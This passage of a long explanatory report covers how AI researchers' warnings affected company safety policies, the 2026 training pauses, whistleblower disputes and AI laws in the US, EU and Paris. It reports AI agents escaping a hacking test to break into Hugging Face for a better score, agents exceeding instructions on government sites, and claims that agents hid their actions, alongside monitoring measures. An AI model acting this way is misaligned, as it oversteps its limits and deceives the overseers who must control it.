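| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | Human extinction | None given | About 10% |
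| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |

Fewer than one in five of the researchers invited to the 2022 survey answered it, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. The disputed estimates of laboratory pandemics were based partly on counts of past events, but none of these figures is. Christiano says his numbers express personal beliefs and do not come from a precise model. The figures are good evidence that some well-informed people are seriously worried, but poor evidence of whether the true risk is 2% or 20%.

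Other critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. Even if they are right about priorities, extinction could still be a real danger.

### Are the warnings self-serving?

Some critics call the warnings advertising, because a company that says its product is powerful enough to end civilisation is also telling customers that it is very powerful. Yossi Keshet, an Israeli AI researcher, doubted that the remorse was real and told Shaked that people who earn such sums "don't regret what they do". Some executives' behaviour supports him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was losing sleep over AI, but told *The Atlantic* that he had no regrets about ChatGPT. Elon Musk signed the letter calling for a pause in March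 that year and announced his own AI company in July.

The sums were even larger in 2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was also preparing an offering. A reputation for responsibility could attract investors and staff. But a warning in a share prospectus is weak evidence for or against a company's sincerity, because American law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and disclosure protects them from later lawsuits.

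The most substantial accusation is that big companies want rules to shut out smaller ones. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that large companies were stoking fear of extinction because strict rules would hurt competitors who give their models away. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to capture regulators. Leading companies can afford lawyers and safety tests that a startup cannot, and an agreement to slow the most advanced work might preserve their lead.

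This fits the executives who signed "Pacing the Frontier" better than it fits others in the debate. Bengio works at a university and a nonprofit. Hinton left Google before he campaigned, though he was 75 and had sold his company to Google for $44 million ten years earlier, so he probably gave up little by leaving. Coxon criticised both of his former employers while they were preparing to sell shares. Christiano helps govern a company's foundation, and he asked that company to stop some of its most valuable research.

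Even with the executives, we can't infer the motive from the request alone. Someone who sincerely feared the race but could not stop it alone would ask for rules that bind everybody, and so would someone who wanted to protect a lead. A company's willingness to accept disadvantages that its rivals avoid is better evidence. OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, weeks after its chief scientist's signature appeared. The statement didn't call for a unilateral halt, so the training is consistent with what he signed, but it gives the critics a fair reason to doubt that he gave up much by signing.

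A self-interested warning can still be true. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing during the 1974 moratorium, and the NIH guidelines were sensible anyway. Outsiders should give little weight to an executive's unsupported forecast of doom, but they can give more to claims that others can check, such as a report that a model broke into another company's computers.

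## Have the warnings changed how AI research and AI companies work?

The warnings have changed some habits, but nearly all the changes are voluntary, and the biggest ones followed accidents. Researchers now answer questions about possible harm when they submit papers, and people who leave AI companies can criticise them more freely than in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026, but earlier that year Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known promise, to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

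### Joseph Redmon and the NeurIPS statements

Joseph Redmon was the main creator of YOLO, a program that finds objects such as people and cars in live video. In February 2020 he wrote on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because the military uses and privacy concerns had become "impossible to ignore". He had seen these problems coming, and in a 2018 paper he joked uneasily about military interest in the field while noting that the US Navy's research office funded him. This foresight puts him closer to guilty regret than Geoffrey Hinton. His departure had little effect on the technology, since other programmers released a better version of YOLO that April.

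In the same month as Redmon's post, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, told authors that every paper must include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Redmon was replying to a discussion of the rule, so his post did not prompt it. The rule more likely came from a 2018 proposal by the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues that reviewers should insist that authors disclose the harms their work might do.

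Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of the statements from the 2020 conference and found that they varied widely in how specific they were and how much they said about harm. Some suggested remedies but left it to policymakers or later researchers to carry them out. Carolyn Ashurst and her colleagues, who collected the statements from all of that year's roughly 1,900 papers, concluded that authors had too little guidance and too little incentive to take the task seriously. The organisers rejected only four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

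Neither study could show whether the rule changed anyone's research. A scientist who dropped a project after thinking about its uses would not have submitted a paper on it, so the data would be missing the rule's best results.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. In one item, authors report whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society, and they may answer no and explain why. The checklist takes less work and is easier to verify, but authors can also more easily avoid thinking about those effects.

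### What frontier safety policies promise

A frontier safety policy is a document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It modelled the policy on biosafety levels, which are graded laboratory precautions much like the P1 to P4 levels in the 1976 gene-splicing guidelines.

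Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would test a model during training each time the effective computing power had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. If the tests showed that the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to meet a higher level of protection, with stronger defences against misuse and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it could not meet that level in time, it promised to pause training or delay release until it could.

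OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies similar to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* within eight months of its release, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write their own. A critic in the online discussion of Anthropic's policy thought it had probably done a lot to prompt the others.

The companies mostly check themselves. Government institutes and nonprofits such as METR test some models, but usually at the company's invitation and without the power to stop a release. Still, the policies have sometimes led companies to take more precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. A few days earlier, though, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights from theft by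 some of its own employees.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The promise had exceptions from the start. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to risk catastrophe. In October 2024 the company added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

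Version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted in early 2026, went much further. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic took back its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. It also dropped the fixed safety levels and the checkpoints based on computing power. Instead, it aims to make a "strong argument" that it has contained each risk.

A weaker duty to delay remains. The forum post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* quotes an appendix that requires Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has such an argument. But the duty applies only while the company has a significant lead.

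Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". It now also publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals already pose similar dangers, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must now approve the report. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic thinks the reports will be more candid because a bad one does not automatically block a release.

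Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic will judge the strength of its own arguments. Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the March 2023 pause letter, blames the companies for the race they now cite as an excuse. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he argued that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

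Anthropic's reason is serious, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause. Such a promise is hardest to keep when competitors don't pause, so an exception for competition removes it when people most needed to rely on it. The best defence of the change is that it was honest. The critic who credited the policy with influencing other companies had never expected Anthropic to pause until its safeguards were good enough, and had called its presentation of the policy misleading.

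### The right to criticise an employer

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI policy and forecasting, refused to sign even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. Within days the company told former employees that it would not take their shares, and released most of them from the ban on criticising it.

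In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed. The employees asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

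The companies accepted the easier requests. OpenAI removed the ban from its standard exit papers, set up a hotline for anonymous reports and published its policy on raising concerns. It dropped the ban before the open letter appeared, so Piper's reporting deserves more credit for that change than the letter does. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its own severance agreements contained similar bans, and said it would not enforce them. No leading company is known to have fully accepted the last request, which would let employees decide when a secret should become public.

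In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they say that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

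Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and with whom. But the firings could discourage others even if OpenAI had good grounds. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the three warned of a "chilling" effect. Researchers can now fairly safely resign and then criticise in general terms, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic that September, but sharing details while employed is still risky. Those details are what outsiders most need to check a warning.

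### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement within hours of its publication in July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. Endorsing it required little of the companies, since its one request was to the US government.

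The pauses were more disruptive. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped the test environment during a test of their hacking skills, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to get a better score. OpenAI immediately paused tasks in its research systems that let its most capable models run code or use tools with internet access, then restored the tasks one by one.

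OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When this was published on 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on its new model, Astra. Other research continued. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. If the monitoring system flags a likely serious breach, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

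Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, a model took unauthorised actions during a hacking test run by a British government institute. Then, in late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

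The break-in explains OpenAI's pause better than the employees' July statement does, because the company stopped the riskiest work immediately and named the incident as one of its two reasons. The other was early evidence that Astra might reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's frontier safety policy, so the policy probably had some effect too. The July statement may have made it easier to announce a pause that investors and customers might dislike, and a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI called the first pauses a possible success for it.

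The pauses also gave rivals no assurance about the future. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Compulsory outside audits are one of the few ways to verify a pause, but Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for them (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

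### Dario Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the fullest case for pacing from inside the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which showed that a group of AI agents could pursue a goal fanatically and attack targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

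Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He argues that an extra year or two would be useful now, because today's models show many of the failures that researchers need to study. His point about technical research is fair, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to write laws.

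He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination could be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators.

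On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and stop companies from training or releasing models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. But he called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead and AI has great benefits.

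Anthropic also took some immediate steps. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Eadicicco (2026) adds in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

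Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six of the longer waits would add 12 to 18 months. Even 12 weeks is probably too high, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

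The six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice because, as Amodei points out, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors don't seem to have been alarmed, though one morning's price is weak evidence of how much the company gave up.

Others want far more than Amodei proposes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Whether Amodei's plan is enough therefore depends largely on how long it will take to solve alignment, which nobody knows.

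OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that they don't specify a waiting period or who would enforce the limits.

### Which steps depend on someone else?

| Step | Position in early December 2026 | What it depends on |
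|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face incident | Completed after two weeks, with some work held longer | OpenAI alone |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Begun | Anthropic alone |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Under way | Anthropic alone |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Adopted as an experiment | Anthropic alone |
| Anthropic's duty to delay under version 3.0 | In its policy | Anthropic having a significant lead |
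| A coordinated voluntary pause | Discussed by Altman | Rival companies |
| A 60-to-90-day wait for every company | Proposed by Amodei | A new law |
| Limits that include China | Proposed by Amodei | Other governments |

Companies have taken only the steps they can take alone, and these last days or weeks. The longer steps all need rivals or governments to act.

The NeurIPS checklist best meets the four tests of a durable safeguard. It is written down, the conference can reject papers that omit it, it has survived several changes of organisers, and it applies even to authors who think it is a waste of time. But it covers only one conference, and it requires people to answer questions, not to avoid dangerous work.

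The companies' safety policies and pacing promises pass only the first test. Outside evaluators may notice a broken promise, but they can't make a company keep it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the company's scaling policy as voluntary and separate from the framework it uses to comply with the law. The policies don't bind rivals, and they have yet to outlast the people who wrote them. Anthropic made its promise to pause and withdrew it less than three years later, both times with Amodei in charge.

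## Have the warnings produced law or international agreement on AI?

The warnings have helped to produce several laws and international meetings, but none of these slows AI development. California, New York and the European Union have passed rules that require the largest developers to explain how they handle severe risks and to report serious incidents. Researchers helped to write some of these rules, but governors, companies and national governments mostly decided how strict they would be. The warnings of September 2026 drew a great deal of attention in Washington but did not lead to a law.

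### Two open letters and a summit

The March 2023 pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit Max Tegmark co-founded. It asked companies to stop training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. KUNC's *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023) reports more than 30,000 signatures. No company paused training, and no government imposed the moratorium.

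That May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no specific proposals, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it together with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The vaguer statement had a more visible effect on governments than the pause letter. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded publicly almost at once, and a week later he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. But the heads of the same three companies may already have persuaded him when he met them a few days before the statement came out, and he also wanted a leading role for Britain after Brexit. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual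 address to the European Parliament. The pause letter also had some effect. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament responded to it by calling for a world summit.

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration created no duties, but the summit led to an international scientific report and government institutes that test AI models, and both still exist.

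### The safety institutes and Bengio's report

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes that week. Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had both raised the alarm about AI, advised the task force that became the British institute, and in April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the American one. Haas expected epistemic communities to gain lasting influence through such government roles.

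Both institutes survived a change of government, though both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Neither can make a company hand over a model. White notes in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute. The news came out at about the time Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for outside evaluators in every leading company.

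Sunak also asked Bengio to chair what became the *International AI Safety Report*. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence and recommends no policies, which is partly why governments that disagree about regulation could support it. It gives officials a common set of facts, but it is hard to trace any particular rule to it.

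### Four attempts at a law

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors | State attorney general | 10% of the computing cost of training, more for repeats | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
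| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |

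California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of a warning leading to a bill. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, co-sponsored it through its political arm. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote to Californian leaders in support, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did venture capital investors and several Democratic members of Congress. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it targeted models based on their size and cost when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous.

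Newsom then turned to a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto, followed the report closely. People who had thought the first bill went too far therefore shaped the law's content at least as much as those who had raised the alarm.

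SB 53 lets California enforce a company's own safety promises. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

The incident rule has a similar gap. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton believes the agents in the break-in conspired to hide what they had done. If he is right, OpenAI might have had to report the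 incident on that ground.

The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and only when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It does not cover an engineer on another team, or a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper or an outside scientist. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 were accused of mishandling sensitive information, and the law would not protect them merely for working with outsiders.

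The version of New York's law that legislators passed in June 2025, with Hinton's and Bengio's support, would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The final law omits that ban and is close to California's.

The EU has the furthest-reaching rules, but its AI Act was not a response to the letters. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and governments were discussing general-purpose AI well before ChatGPT came out. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models behind such products, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. The compromise put light duties on most general-purpose models and heavier ones on those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations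 poses such a risk.

Researchers had more influence over the details, which the Act left to a code of practice. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code's chapter on safety and security. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

### Washington's answer to the calls for pacing

Researchers have been advising Congress since 2023. At a Senate hearing that July, run by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, Bengio and Russell suggested ways to regulate AI (Press Herald). In September Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced models. Later that autumn Tegmark told the Washington Examiner that legislators needed to "walk the walk and pass the laws" (*Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*). Blumenthal and Hawley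 were still asking for a vote on an AI bill in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen. He conceded that the country could have guardrails. David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science advisers, told companies frightened by their own models to go ahead and slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

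Each company can slow its own work, as OpenAI and Anthropic did that year, but agreeing to slow down together may be illegal. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to train fewer or weaker models could look much like that. Arguing that the agreement is for safety might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous engineering.

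AI companies therefore asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

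Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a lawsuit had already accused the four companies of harming paying subscribers by agreeing to slow down. Executives' public praise for Amodei's essay would be weak evidence of such a deal, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage talks about common limits.

The administration opposed both compulsory rules and the exemption that would have made a voluntary agreement legally safe. That left companies free to pause only on their own, which is the hardest way for them to do it. If Congress set the same limits for every company, they would need the exemption much less, because they would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with their rivals.

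### The Senate briefing and the Sanders–Casar bill

Hinton spoke to senators on 16 September at a private briefing convened by Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other speakers as Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to act. He wanted the government to have independent evaluators test models, and he said the senators had been receptive when he compared this to the approval of new medicines. Ma reports his view that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel and not its brakes.

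A week later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls the "corporate death penalty". The public call that Hinton signed in October 2025 had asked only for a conditional ban.

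Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind (Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026)). The bill's definition of superintelligence is a serious weakness. In the sponsors' summary, the term includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale do this, so the permanent ban might cover products that the sponsors meant only to regulate.

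The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and a more modest effort also failed. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. By 29 September the negotiations had stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes the Republican negotiator, Ted Cruz, as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill".

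### Was it the words or the incidents?

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and employees published their joint statement on pacing the same month. Neither led to a federal law that summer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and within about 36 hours members of both parties had called for new rules. Even Cruz, a leading advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

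That timing suggests that Coxon's words moved politicians more than the break-in did, though Congress is usually away in August, which accounts for part of the delay, and Axios describes Washington as already rattled by the break-in. Mrinank Sharma's resignation in February, before any such incident, had drawn far less attention. Most likely, the break-in made the warning believable, and the warning gave politicians an occasion to respond. An election was also eight weeks away, and voters were angry about data centres.

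The timing also shows that neither achieved much in Congress. OpenAI disclosed more hacks by its agents on 25 September, and four days later the Senate talks were stalled. Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have prompted his proposal. The most concrete official response came from California, where Newsom on 18 September ordered faster implementation of a state law calling for independent oversight of AI companies. Fortune, however, places his order among a rush of proposals from possible presidential candidates.

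California and New York passed their earlier AI laws before any AI system had broken out of a test and into another company's computers, so concern about future harm must have been a major reason for them. In this respect they resemble the 1976 gene-splicing rules. The incidents of 2026 have led to pauses, investigations and speeches, but so far no federal statute.

### The case against stricter rules

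The opponents' main argument is about competition with China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". White reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused American companies of fearmongering and that China had no plans to slow down, which gives Johnson's argument some support.

This argument is strong against a long American pause that China does not join, but weak against the laws that states have passed, because writing a safety framework and reporting accidents take a large company very little time. China's minister of state security also warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party. That threat gives Beijing a motive for some controls, though not necessarily for an agreement with Washington.

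The second argument is that rules written too early will stifle useful products. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, wants "light-touch" regulation that deals with the central concerns without sacrificing innovation. Li and others feared that under SB 1047, developers would stop releasing models for anyone to download because they could be liable for what strangers did with them. That objection was reasonable, but it applies much less to SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

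Sacks suggested that existing law gives companies enough reason to be careful, since they would face enormous claims if a product enabled a damaging cyberattack. Liability encourages companies to guard against harms they could pay for. It works badly for the largest harms, because a company can lose no more than it owns, and compensation after a catastrophe comes too late for the victims.

Critics also fear that the leading companies will write the rules to suit themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". This fear is a good reason not to let companies agree in private on a limit to the pace of AI development, but it is less convincing as an account of the laws. If the biggest companies wanted strict rules to shut out competitors, OpenAI, Google and Meta could have supported SB 1047, but they opposed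 it. SB 53 also places its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues, which spares most start-ups. The greater danger is probably that companies will accept mild laws and use them to argue that nothing stronger is needed.

### The Paris Call

The international response was weaker than the laws. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers, in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The resulting Paris Call promises common methods for testing models, faster warnings about serious incidents, and clearer responsibility for harm.

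Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Britain, France, Japan and Canada signed, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

Some of the promises are specific. Developers commit to having a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to offering employees confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked their companies for something similar in their 2024 open letter, though nothing shows that the letter inspired this passage. Other promises are looser. For example, developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

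Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA complained the Call is too weak. The complaint is fair, since the text sets no deadline, penalty or limit on what companies may build. Its specific promises could still be useful, because journalists and legislators can check whether a company has a shutdown mechanism or a government has opened a reporting channel.

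### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats changed hands. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs.

The new Democratic majority's plans are closer to steering AI, in Hinton's metaphor, than to banning it. According to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan intends to propose independent testing of leading models and a law making clear that companies can be responsible for what their systems do. Democrats also want to question AI executives under oath.

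Trump can veto any of these bills, and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. They could attach AI rules to spending or defence bills that have to pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, thought a crisis might build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. The thalidomide disaster built support in a similar way for Senator Kefauver's drug bill, which was already before Congress. Even if Trump vetoes a testing bill drafted in 2027, Congress could have a text ready to take up after a later crisis.

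### Which measures are likely to last?

Executive orders are the easiest safeguards to lose. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The safety institutes have lasted longer, but they fail the enforcement test. The Paris Call passes only one of the four tests, which is that it is written down.

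SB 53 passes the first two tests and binds the developers it covers, whatever their managers think of the warnings. The third test is about to begin, because Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The federal government is a greater threat to the law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could also override those laws, though such a bill would not pass easily, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a proposal to block state regulation for years.

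The EU AI Act has the best prospects of lasting. It applies to American companies that sell in Europe, and changing it requires the agreement of the European Parliament and most national governments. It has outlasted one parliamentary election, though the Commission that enforces it still has the same president, Ursula von der Leyen. The Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models for only four months.

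## How far do the earlier cases carry over to AI?

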